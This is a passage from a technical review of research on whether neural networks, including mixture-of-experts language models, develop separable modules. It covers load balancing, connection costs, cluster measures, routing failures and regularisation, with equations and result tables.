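
where $f_i^{\,j}$ and $P_i^{\,j}$ are the same token share and mean probability as before, but counted within micro-batch $j$. Their alternative first averages both quantities over the global batch:

$$L_{\text{global}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{f}_i \bar{P}_i$$

Suppose there are two experts and two micro-batches, one of French and one of algebra. If the router sends all the French to the first expert and all the algebra to the second, with probability 1, each micro-batch gives a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 0) = 2$, the highest possible. Over the global batch, each expert has a share of one half, so the penalty is $2 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 1$, the lowest possible. Calculating the penalty per micro-batch therefore pushes the router to spread each document over all the experts, while calculating it over the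 global batch allows a perfect division by subject.

Qiu and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team, tested both rules on models of three sizes. The smallest had 64 experts and the other two had 160. Each model used 4 of these per token, plus 4 shared experts. The global rule only requires chips to exchange one count per expert. When there were too few chips to process a global batch at once, a buffer added up the counts from successive micro-batches. The table gives perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token (lower is better), and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

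| Model (total / active parameters) | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 / 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 / 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 / 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 / 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

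The improvement came from the greater variety of tokens in a larger batch. A larger batch also contains more tokens, which could give a steadier estimate of the loads, so the researchers tested the effect of variety separately. They balanced over a random sample of tokens from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch. In the small model with 120 billion training tokens, perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch.

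Weakening the micro-batch penalty did not have the same effect. At an eighth of the original weight, perplexity was still 8.159. The timing of global balancing mattered more. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching from micro-batch to global balancing at step 10,000 lowered perplexity from 7.383 to 7.283, still well above the 7.199 reached with global balancing from the start. Routing choices seem to become fixed early in training, so a little extra training may not be enough to add specialisation to a finished model.

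The balancing rule also changed how much the experts specialised. Under micro-batch balancing, the experts handled similar shares of the code, mathematics and English literature tokens, and no expert was chosen for more than 15% of the tokens in any of these subjects. Under global balancing, many experts were chosen for over 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text used many of the same experts, which hardly overlapped with the experts used for code. General English text was much less concentrated in particular experts.

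This is good evidence for the forecast's second premise, that sparse use makes parts specialise. The router received no subject labels, and the division appeared once a rule that opposed it had been relaxed. The models also predicted text better, so ordinary training should favour the division. Qiu and colleagues measured how often the router chose each expert but did not remove any experts, so this is not yet evidence of separability.

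Specialisation slowed training. In the largest model, switching from micro-batch to global balancing lengthened a training step from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds, mostly because loads within the micro-batches became uneven. Adding a micro-batch penalty with 1% of the weight of the global one cut this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. The slowdown is a reason to limit specialisation, but it was only a few per cent here, and global balancing produced a better model.

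Developers have partly moved away from strict local balancing. DeepSeek-V3's developers also counted loads over the whole batch, and Wang and colleagues' EMO needs global balancing because it confines each document to a pool of experts. But Sarkar and colleagues, who trained their 2026 models without a batch-level balancing loss, still kept one that evens out the use of experts within each sequence.

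### Memory and traffic between machines

Memory costs work in the other direction. Shazeer said that anyone serving an MoE should have enough fast memory for the whole model. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. Each GPU in the Amazon study has 179 gigabytes for the model and its working data, so the weights alone would need four GPUs. The 37 billion weights active for one token would easily fit on one.

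A hospital that could keep the medical part of such a model and delete the rest might need a quarter of the hardware. Someone running a model alone on a laptop would also benefit if each conversation used only a small group of experts, since no other users' requests would need the rest. But these savings go to whoever runs the finished model, and the ordinary training loss doesn't include them, so it doesn't favour arranging the experts this way unless a developer adds a rule.

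Communication also affects training. A typical machine in a cluster holds eight GPUs with fast links between them, but the links to other machines are slower. Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading a layer's experts over more GPUs helped as long as the GPUs were all in one machine, and hurt once they spanned several. If a layer's 128 experts sit on 16 machines, eight on each, a token sent to 8 random experts reaches 6.6 machines on average. Limiting each token to four machines would cut that number by about 40%. The router would then have to choose good combinations of experts from the same few machines, and experts that shared a machine would train together more often.

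That creates a real but limited pressure towards groups of cooperating experts. The cap applies to each token separately, so the next token in the same document can go to a different set of four machines. The groups would also reflect how the experts are divided among machines, which need not correspond to subjects. And the pressure disappears when all the experts of a layer fit inside one machine, as they did in the four models that Sarkar and colleagues trained to check their predictions.

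### Which costs favour separable parts?

The cost of memory is the strongest financial reason to want separable parts. Slow links between machines are a weaker reason to form groups during training. Balancing load within small batches works directly against dividing the network by subject. Serving large, mixed batches removes most of the benefit of such a division and makes an uneven one expensive.

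Later experts can depend on earlier ones without adding arithmetic or traffic, because the token passes through the earlier layers anyway. Cost pressure therefore does not discourage this dependence. It becomes a problem only when somebody removes the earlier experts, which ordinary MoE training never does.

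## Does a cost on connections make small networks modular?

Developers of large language models pay for arithmetic, memory and traffic between chips. Animals face a similar constraint, because each nerve connection takes material to build and energy to use. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in the 1890s have suspected that natural selection for wiring that uses less of both made the brain modular as a side effect. Computer experiments can test this more cleanly than the history of brains or language models can, because researchers can run the same small network with and without a penalty on its connections.

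### Evolving networks with a price on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns counted as an object, and the network had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. The task has natural parts, since a network can classify each side separately and then combine the two yes-or-no results. The networks had three layers between the pixels and the output, with at most eight, four and two neurons. A network's performance was the share of the 256 possible images it classified correctly.

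The networks evolved instead of learning by training. In each generation, the better networks in a population of 1,000 had more offspring, and random mutations added a connection, removed one or changed a weight. Fifty trials selected for performance alone. Another 50 also selected for low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Cost was the weaker pressure because it affected only a quarter of the selection decisions. After 25,000 generations, the researchers took the best network from each trial and measured its wiring with the score $Q$, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected in a random network.

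| Result | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials where the best split put left and right pixels in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with neurons that answered each side's question perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

A neuron that answers the question for one side is nearly a separable part, because anyone could read its answer and ignore the other side. So penalizing connections produced more than clustered wiring, at least in a large minority of trials.

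To see why selection for performance alone did not produce modularity, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at every level of modularity, so selecting for performance did not favor the modular ones. Among the lower-cost perfect networks, those with the lowest cost were the most modular. Modularity also evolved when the cost was simply the number of connections, but not when the second objective was a random number or when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them.

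One control task is important for the forecast about large models. The network had to detect whether any four of eight pixels were on, which requires information from all eight and doesn't divide into left and right parts. A connection cost raised $Q$ on this task too, though by less. Wiring that keeps the connection cost low tends to be clustered even when the task has no separate parts, so a high $Q$ is weak evidence that the clusters do separate jobs.

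A follow-up, *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga et al., 2016), found that a connection cost also made networks hierarchical, with modules inside modules. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

### Changing goals as a rival cause

Clune and colleagues borrowed their eight-pixel task from research on a different explanation of modularity. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved networks under a goal that kept changing but always used the same sub-goals. For example, the goal might alternate between "an object on both sides" and "an object on either side". The networks developed a module for each sub-goal, and when the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules. Kashtan and Alon suggested that changing goals steer a population towards networks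 that are close to a good solution for every goal, and that these are the modular ones.

Alon's group reports in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) that under a fixed goal, even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that improve its performance and reduce its modularity. *Facilitated Variation* describes circuits of simple logic gates that did not evolve to be modular, even though their fixed goal consisted of two identical sub-goals and a rule for combining the answers. These results count against the idea that optimizing for performance alone will divide a network along the lines of its task.

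Changing goals can make networks modular, but only under some conditions. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one simulation. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) points out that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. Clune and Mouret, who favour the rival explanation, are among that paper's authors, but *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also provides evidence that the effect fails in some types of network. In its model, genes that regulate one another faced alternating targets, and modularity did not increase under any settings the researchers tried.

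Clune and colleagues also compared a connection cost with changing goals as causes of modularity. A connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective rate of change, and more than goals that changed slowly. Combining the two produced more than either alone. In these systems, a connection cost is enough without changing goals, which makes it the more dependable cause.

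Modules can also form in other ways. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) proposes that they form when one set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity while keeping an old one. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that selection for a second pattern raised modularity, and more so in sparser networks. Sparse wiring can also arise without an explicit penalty on connections. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, networks become sparse if mutations multiply a connection's strength by a random number instead of adding a random number to it, because a connection near zero then stays near zero. The resulting networks were modular if the goal tied particular inputs to particular outputs.

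These findings fit together if modules need two things, sparse wiring and a task that comes apart. A price on connections supplies the first.

### Looking for clusters in trained networks

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, might respond differently from evolution to a penalty on connections. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 experiment in which a preference for short connections made a trained network more modular, and a later attempt that failed to reproduce the result with other learning algorithms.

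In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for modules in ordinary trained networks. They divided each network's neurons into $k = 12$ groups and scored the division by the normalised cut. This score, used here without the factor of one half, is the sum of the shares of each group's connection strength that lead outside the group.

Checking every possible division of the neurons into groups would take far too long, so the algorithm gives each neuron a set of coordinates, using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. Strongly connected neurons get nearby coordinates, and the algorithm then groups neurons that are close together.

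The score depends on how a network's weights are arranged. For example, a network might have two inputs and two outputs, with a weight of 0.9 from each input to its own output and 0.1 to the other. If each input is grouped with its own output, each pair has a total line strength of 2, of which 0.2 leads outside, so the normalised cut is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. If the same four weights are rearranged so that both 0.9s lead to the first output, the best division into two groups scores 1.05. Comparing each trained network with its 50 shuffled copies, which have the same sparsity, isolates the effect of the arrangement.

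If you pick a group at random and then pick one of its lines with probability proportional to strength, the chance that the line leads out of the group is the normalised cut divided by the number of groups, $k$.

Their main networks had four layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. After ordinary training, they pruned the networks, gradually removing the smallest weights as training continued, until 90% were gone. They chose pruning because of evidence that pressure to save connections makes biological networks modular. They also tried three common additions to training: dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step; L1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss; and L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared weights. In the table, a lower score means clearer clusters.

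| Addition to training | Before pruning: trained (shuffled) | After pruning: trained (shuffled) | Pruned networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.02 (10.17) | 8.88 (9.18) | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 (10.30) | 8.35 (9.25) | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 (6.50) | 10.06 (2.72) | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 (9.39) | 8.34 (8.60) | 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the score of the plain networks by 1.14, but the score of the shuffled copies also fell, by 0.98. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer weights, regardless of their position. The rest was reliable but small. In a pruned plain network, 74% of a typical group's connection strength still led out of the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. Dropout lowered the 74% to 70%. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of this research, described the trained networks as still "rather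 monolithic in an absolute sense".

The L1 results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a cost on connections alone makes networks modular. An L1 penalty applies to every unit of weight, so it is the closest thing in ordinary training to such a cost. Yet the L1 networks were far less clustered than their shuffled copies. A likely reason is that L1 leaves only a few strong weights. Shuffling would scatter these into many small, separate groups, while a working network has to use them to connect its parts.

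L1 did not always have this effect. Filan and colleagues trained other networks to calculate 512 polynomials at once, each a sum of terms such as $x^2y$ or $xy^2$. The polynomials share their terms, so a network can calculate each term once and then combine the results. With L1 and pruning, these networks scored 6.67, against 8.47 for their shuffled copies, and each of the five scored better than all of its shuffled copies.

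The type of network mattered as well. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks trained on digits or pictures of clothing was more modular than all its shuffled versions, with or without dropout, L1 or L2. A larger one trained on small photographs reliably was when trained with dropout. Six well-known image classifiers that other researchers had trained were each more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, though sometimes by very little (4.13 against 4.19 in one case). These results contradict a general claim that regularisation causes modularity. Dropout also helped more consistently than L1, even though it doesn't penalise connections and L1 does.

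Clusters are easier to get when researchers build them into the initial weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each neuron one of ten tags and began training with stronger weights between neurons with the same tag. The pruned digit networks scored 5.75, with no loss of accuracy, but the method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

### What the clusters do

Some of Filan and colleagues' experiments varied the data instead of the training. In one pair, each image showed two digits side by side. In the first task, both halves showed the same digit. In the second, the digits were unrelated, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Reading the halves separately helps with the second task, and its pruned networks beat their shuffled copies by 0.72, against 0.11 for the first. With pictures of clothing, the difference between the tasks was much smaller (0.41 against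 0.35).

Another experiment tested more directly whether networks divide by subject. It mixed the digits with a second kind of image, vertical lines for the network to count. If one region handled digits and another handled lines, the mixture should have produced clearer clusters than either dataset alone. The plain networks scored 7.36 on lines, 8.88 on digits and 7.96 on the mixture, so there was no sign of a division. The researchers acknowledge that the line images were very artificial, but the result is still evidence against the forecast.

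Networks also formed clusters when there was nothing meaningful to learn. Filan and colleagues trained networks to memorise 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout became about as clustered as those trained on real digits. With 60,000 such images, too many to memorise, no such clustering appeared. Clusters seem to accompany successful learning of any kind, so they are weak evidence about the structure of the data.

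In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, most of the same researchers then tested whether the clusters had functions. They deleted each cluster, one layer at a time, and compared the damage to that caused by deleting each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More clusters than expected were unusually important, but the typical cluster often wasn't. In the network trained on small photographs, deleting the typical cluster did less harm than deleting random neurons.

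They also looked at which image categories lost accuracy when a cluster was disabled. Disabling a module for recognising cats would greatly reduce accuracy on cats but not on lorries. In every network they tested this way, the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit categories was smaller on average for clusters than for random groups. The researchers also generated artificial images to excite each cluster as strongly as possible, and in most of the networks a single image excited a cluster more than it excited a random group. The clusters apparently specialise in related visual features that many categories share, rather than in particular categories.

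### How few connections does specialisation need?

Filan and colleagues studied whatever clusters training produced, whereas Béna and Goodman fixed the wiring in advance and measured what each part learned. Their two-digit network showed that clustered wiring does not guarantee specialised modules. Judging how far that result extends requires knowing how they measured specialisation and what else affected it.

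They used three measures, each based on a different idea of what a specialised module is:

- **Probing.** Freeze the network, train a small reader on one module's activity to name a digit, and see how often it is right.
- **Ablation.** Train a reader on the activity of both modules, silence one module, and see which digit the reader can no longer name.
- **Correlation.** Keep one digit fixed, vary the other, and see how similar the module's activity stays.

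Let $M(m,k)$ be the score of module $m$ on digit $k$, and $b$ the score that would mean no relationship, which is 0.1 for guessing one digit out of ten. The measure of specialisation is

$$\bar{M}(m,k) = \frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\Big|\big[\bar{M}(0,0)-\bar{M}(0,1)\big]-\big[\bar{M}(1,0)-\bar{M}(1,1)\big]\Big|$$

Suppose that, for both modules, a reader can name the module's own digit 91% of the time and the other module's digit 55% of the time. The adjusted scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and $F$ is 0.4. $F$ would be 1 if each module revealed everything about its own digit and nothing about the other.

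The earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, reports that modules specialised only when the connections between them were very sparse. Each module had 100 neurons, which allows 10,000 connections in each direction. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of these (100 connections) were present, even though sharing one bit would have been enough for the task. The third measure, based on the 5% of weights most useful for naming one digit, started to rise substantially at about 11%.

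Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may have been so extreme because the modules needed to communicate so little. If two modules had to exchange a lot of information, they might remain specialised with more connections between them, or they might need so many that the division disappeared. The experiment can't show which would happen.

Specialisation depended on several conditions, including wiring. It disappeared when the two digits were often the same, because one digit was then a good predictor of the other. It was stronger when the modules received different sets of letters, which have less in common than two digits from the same set. A narrow layer between the modules and the answer also strengthened it, as did a shared output.

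The variation most relevant to an MoE gave both digits to both modules. Specialisation was then much weaker, and it depended mainly on the size of the modules rather than the number of connections between them. Modules divided the work when they became too small for either to read both digits alone. In the other arrangement, having few connections between the modules had encouraged specialisation.

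Specialisation also changed while the network was working. The researchers measured it at each step and found that modules with many connections between them lost most of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate. When the images were noisy, so that each step brought new information, specialisation kept falling.

### Charging for distance

In the brain, a long connection uses more resources than a short one. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) and Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) imitated this by giving artificial neurons positions in space and penalising connections during training. Their networks became modular, but Béna and Goodman note that both groups had to add another regularisation or optimisation technique first. These results partly support Dean's idea of letting distances between chips shape a model, but suggest that distance alone may not be enough. Liu, Gan and Tegmark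 wanted to make networks easier to interpret, so their modules count as encouraged rather than organic.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) similarly reports that networks trained to remember two independent things mixed them until the researchers added a rule that separated the groups of neurons.

### From toy networks to language models

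Clune and colleagues' pixel network has at most 129 adjustable numbers, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. But the findings differed even between two kinds of small image classifier, so the type of network and the task may matter at least as much as size. Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers and left other kinds of network as an open question. Weight-sparse transformers like those of Gao and colleagues are the nearest test of the same idea on language.

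Language models are also usually trained without the penalty on each connection that made Clune and colleagues' networks modular. An MoE reduces arithmetic, but its usual training loss doesn't include such a penalty. Developers often add weight decay, which is related to L2 regularisation, but L2 had no consistent effect on clusters in Filan and colleagues' networks.

Even a real penalty on connections might not separate subjects, because it also rewards sharing. Suppose two tasks need the same intermediate result, which takes 50 connections to compute, and each needs 10 more to use it. Two independent modules would need 120 connections, while a network that computed the result once would need 70. The left and right halves of an eight-pixel image have almost nothing to share, but legal and medical texts have most of their grammar and vocabulary in common. The network with the fewest connections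 that could handle both kinds of text would probably have a large shared part, and deleting that part would damage performance on both subjects.

Training a language model is closer to pursuing a single fixed goal with many parts than to Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. Documents do resemble the changing goals in that they keep presenting the same sub-problems, such as grammar, arithmetic and facts about the world, in new combinations. But training averages over many documents at every step, whereas in the evolution experiments the whole population pursued one goal for a while and then another. Evolved networks lost their modules when the goal was fixed. The comparison with language models is only an analogy, and nobody has shown that gradient descent on text behaves like evolution in this respect.

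Béna and Goodman's experiments are the most direct comparison for an MoE layer. Its experts are like modules that can all receive the same inputs, since the router may send any token to any expert. In the toy network, such modules specialised when each was too small to do everything, and a single expert is certainly too small to hold all of a language model's knowledge. But every later layer can receive the experts' combined output, a list of thousands of numbers, which is a far wider channel than the few connections that kept the toy modules separate. If the comparison holds, the experts in an ordinary MoE should differ in what they do, but it should still be hard to remove one group without disturbing the rest.

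## Does training find modules when the task has them?

Nobody knows what the right modules for language would be, so if a language model has no modules, the reason may be that the task has none. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks out of known parts, which guarantees that a modular solution exists, and check whether gradient descent finds it.

### Learned routing against perfect routing

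Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small models on tasks of this kind. In the simplest version, each example consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names one of $R$ rules. The correct answer is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

One rule might be $2x_1 - x_2$ and another $0.5x_1 + 3x_2$. Other versions had rules suited to attention or to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32. The modular models had one module per rule and added up the modules' answers $\hat{y}_m$ with weights $p_m$:

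$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m=1}^{R} p_m\,\hat{y}_m$$

The researchers compared four types of model:

- **Monolithic.** One network handles everything.
- **Modular.** Each module sees the numbers and the label, and produces an answer and a confidence score. The scores determine the weights.
- **Modular-op.** The weights depend on the label alone, so the numbers can't distract the routing.
- **GT-Modular** (for "ground truth"). The researchers set the weights themselves, and each rule always has its own module.

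With enough capacity, the first three types can compute anything that GT-Modular can, so if they do worse, training has failed to find a solution that was available. A shortage of data can't be the reason, because every training step used new examples.

GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular models usually beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic models were about as good and sometimes better.

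To see what had gone wrong, Mittal and colleagues measured collapse and specialisation separately. Two of their measures are

$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

where $p(m)$ is a module's average share of the work and $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between modules and rules, meaning how much the active module reveals about the rule. Zero is ideal for both. Suppose there are four equally common rules. Modules 1 and 2 take one rule each, module 4 takes the other two, and module 3 does nothing. Then $C$ is 1, the worst possible value, but $S$ is only 0.25. If all four modules contribute equally to every rule, $C$ is 0 and $S$ is 1.

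Models that learned their routing did badly on both kinds of measure, and did worse as the number of rules increased. Modular-op did slightly better than the ordinary modular models. Even when a model was given the information needed to divide the work correctly, training did not produce the right division.

Mittal and colleagues trained these models without a load-balancing loss, which they suggest as a possible remedy for collapse, and did not tune the training settings. The collapse they saw may therefore be worse than in a well-built MoE. But balancing the load would not by itself make the modules specialise, since each module could handle an equal share of every rule.

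The models also differed from an MoE because every module processed every example. Routing collapse therefore doesn't require a router that shuts some experts out completely. A module with a weight of 0.01 can still fall behind, because the learning signal it receives through its answer is only a hundredth as strong as it would be with a weight of 1.

### Skills learned twice

Ordinary networks have no predefined modules to inspect. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for the weights behind each sub-task by training a mask. They froze a trained network and gave each weight a switch, initially on with a probability of 0.9. They then trained only the switches on one sub-task, with a penalty that turned off weights the sub-task didn't need. The weights left on form the part of the network that performs that sub-task.

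To test for specialisation, researchers trained a network to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks that picked out the weights for each operation overlapped less in the middle layers than at the input and output, which suggests some specialisation. When a feed-forward network kept only its addition weights and was asked to multiply, it tended to add instead.

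Their test of reuse required two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each, although one adder could have done both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a common recurrent network. Answers were taken modulo 100, so random guessing would get 1% right.

| Weights kept | Feed-forward, $a+b$ | Feed-forward, $c+d$ | LSTM, $a+b$ | LSTM, $c+d$ |
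|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate places. The two adders are separable, since removing one leaves the other almost intact, but they are divided by where the numbers enter and leave the network, even though the operation is the same. Training a mask is itself a form of learning, so a mask could pick out weights that the full network never used as a unit. The second row of the table is stronger evidence, since nobody trained those leftover weights to compute $c+d$ alone.

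Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is rare because it requires routing. To reuse one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network must bring the pairs to it in the same format and send each result to the right place. In a standard network, the same weights must both move and transform data, and the researchers found that training rarely separated the two jobs.

They found a similar problem with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a series of moves. They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. That subset still illustrated all the rules for combining commands, but the masked networks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The original networks must therefore have used some weights only for those combinations, rather than relying entirely on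 general rules.

The masks also found weights in image classifiers that mattered mainly for one category. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships but classified other images nearly as well as before. Filan and colleagues' clusters had no such category-specific effects, so searching for weights by what they do can evidently find parts that clustering misses.

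### How a router and its experts develop together

In an MoE layer, the feedback loop behind routing collapse takes a precise form. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, worked out how a single token changes the weights. The router has a list of weights $r_i$ for each expert and gives a token $x$ the score $r_i \cdot x$. If the layer chooses expert $i$, the gradients of the prediction error for $r_i$ and for each row $w_{i,k}$ of the expert's input weights are

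$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i\,x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = \delta_{i,k}\,x$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. Both gradients point along $x$, so an expert and its router weights build up a record of the same tokens. The experts that the layer leaves out learn nothing from this token. Their router weights don't change either, provided the layer calculates its probabilities over the chosen experts alone.

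Suppose two experts compete for the last place in the chosen set, with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 for a French token whose vector $x$ has length 1. The first expert gets the token and reduces the error, and the update adds $0.1x$ to its router weights. Its score for the same token rises to 0.12, so its lead grows from 0.01 to 0.11. Its score for a similar token $x'$, with $x \cdot x' = 0.8$, rises by 0.08. The expert also becomes slightly better at French. If the first expert had increased the error, the update would have lowered its score, but the second expert would still have learned nothing.

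Ahrac and colleagues found signs of this shared history in three open-weight MoE models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the router gave an expert a higher score, neurons inside that expert tended to respond more strongly. This link was already present in OLMoE after 5,000 training steps, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that routing choices seem to become fixed early.

The usual load-balancing loss interferes with this process because it changes every expert's router weights on every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with 64 experts per layer from the same starting weights, one with the load-balancing loss and the other with only a bias for each expert, which sends no gradient to the router. The average cosine similarity between different experts' router weights (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) ranged across layers from 0.57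 to 0.63 with the loss and from 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases.

The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the first model had a second penalty that limits the size of the router's scores. Making the router weights more alike also did little harm to the model's predictions. Perplexity was 15.09 with the loss and 15.01 with the biases.

The same study replaced the learned router with a simple rule. Each expert kept a running average of the tokens it had received, and each new token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to it, with a bias to balance the load. Perplexity rose only to 15.40. The busiest expert received 3.7% more tokens than average, compared with 8.4% for the learned router with biases and 53% for the one with the load-balancing loss. The rule did worst on rare tokens and on those that fell between groups.

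Much of what a router learns may therefore be to match each token with similar earlier ones. That is enough to make experts differ, but the resulting groups of tokens need not match the parts of any task. The experiment used one small model, so larger routers may learn more.

### Better experts that the router doesn't choose

If early accidents settle the routing, a trained router may keep choosing experts when better ones are available. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult maths problems. The model uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token. The researchers drew 32 other sets of eight per token from the 32 experts that the router had scored highest. They ran the model with each set and recorded the probability the model gave to the solution's next token.

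They sorted the tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets. The results below are for the model's last layer.

| | Confident (over 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of next token, router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of next token, best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

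On fragile tokens, the router chose the best of the 33 sets less often than the 3% expected by chance, but it chose one of the ten best slightly more often than chance (37% against 30%). The last layers of three other models also had better sets available on fragile tokens than the ones their routers chose, by 12 to 25 percentage points on average, though OLMoE's router chose the best set more often than chance.

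The 20-point gap in the table overstates what better routing could achieve. The researchers identified the best set by checking it against the next token, which a router can't see in advance. They also looked only at correct solutions, and acknowledge that some tokens in them may have been lucky.

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to what they call a "counterfactual blind spot". The prediction error depends only on the experts that ran, so it doesn't indicate whether others would have done better. The load-balancing loss can make neglected experts run more often, but it depends only on routing statistics, not on how well any expert did.

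They retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the better sets of experts on hard tokens. After this, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts. But on fragile tokens in Qwen's solutions to those problems, the gap between the router's set and the best one did not shrink (19.2 points before retraining, 20.5 after). The router could learn to choose some better sets, but this doesn't show that using them would make the model more modular.

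### Why mixed solutions are easier to find

Poor routing can't explain why a network without a router also fails to separate the parts of its task. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied this with a task that could hardly be more modular. A fully connected network received four numbers and had to apply a different function to each:

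$$y_i = f_i(x_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,4$$

The network could process the four numbers separately, or mix them in early layers and unmix them later. There are vastly more ways to mix them, and ordinary training produced a network that did. So did training with random noise of a constant size added to each neuron. But when the noise was larger for more active neurons, the network's wiring split into four modules.

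Qian and colleagues then derived a penalty that has much the same effect without any noise:

$$L_{\text{WA}} = \sum_{\text{neurons}} h^{2} \sum_{\text{outgoing}} W^2$$

Here $h$ is a neuron's activity and the $W$ are its outgoing weights. Ordinary L2 regularisation, which omits the factor $h^2$, produced no modules.

A simple example shows why activity matters. Suppose two neurons with ReLU activation have to pass on two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. They can carry $a$ and $b$ separately, or carry the mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, from which the next layer can recover both numbers. The squared weights have the same total in both cases, so the L2 penalty is the same. But the second mixture is sometimes negative, so the network has to add a constant of $1/\sqrt{2}$ to stop ReLU from cutting it off. The added constant raises the average value of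 $L_{\text{WA}}$ from 0.67 to 1.17, so minimising $L_{\text{WA}}$ favours carrying the numbers separately.

Dropout also made the wiring modular in their experiments, because switching off a more active neuron causes a larger disturbance. That may explain why dropout produced clusters more consistently than L1 did in Filan and colleagues' networks.

The penalty needs a great deal of data to work. Qian and colleagues estimated the number of examples needed before modules appear as

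$$N^* \sim \beta D \left(\frac{L}{\Delta x^*}\right)^{D}$$

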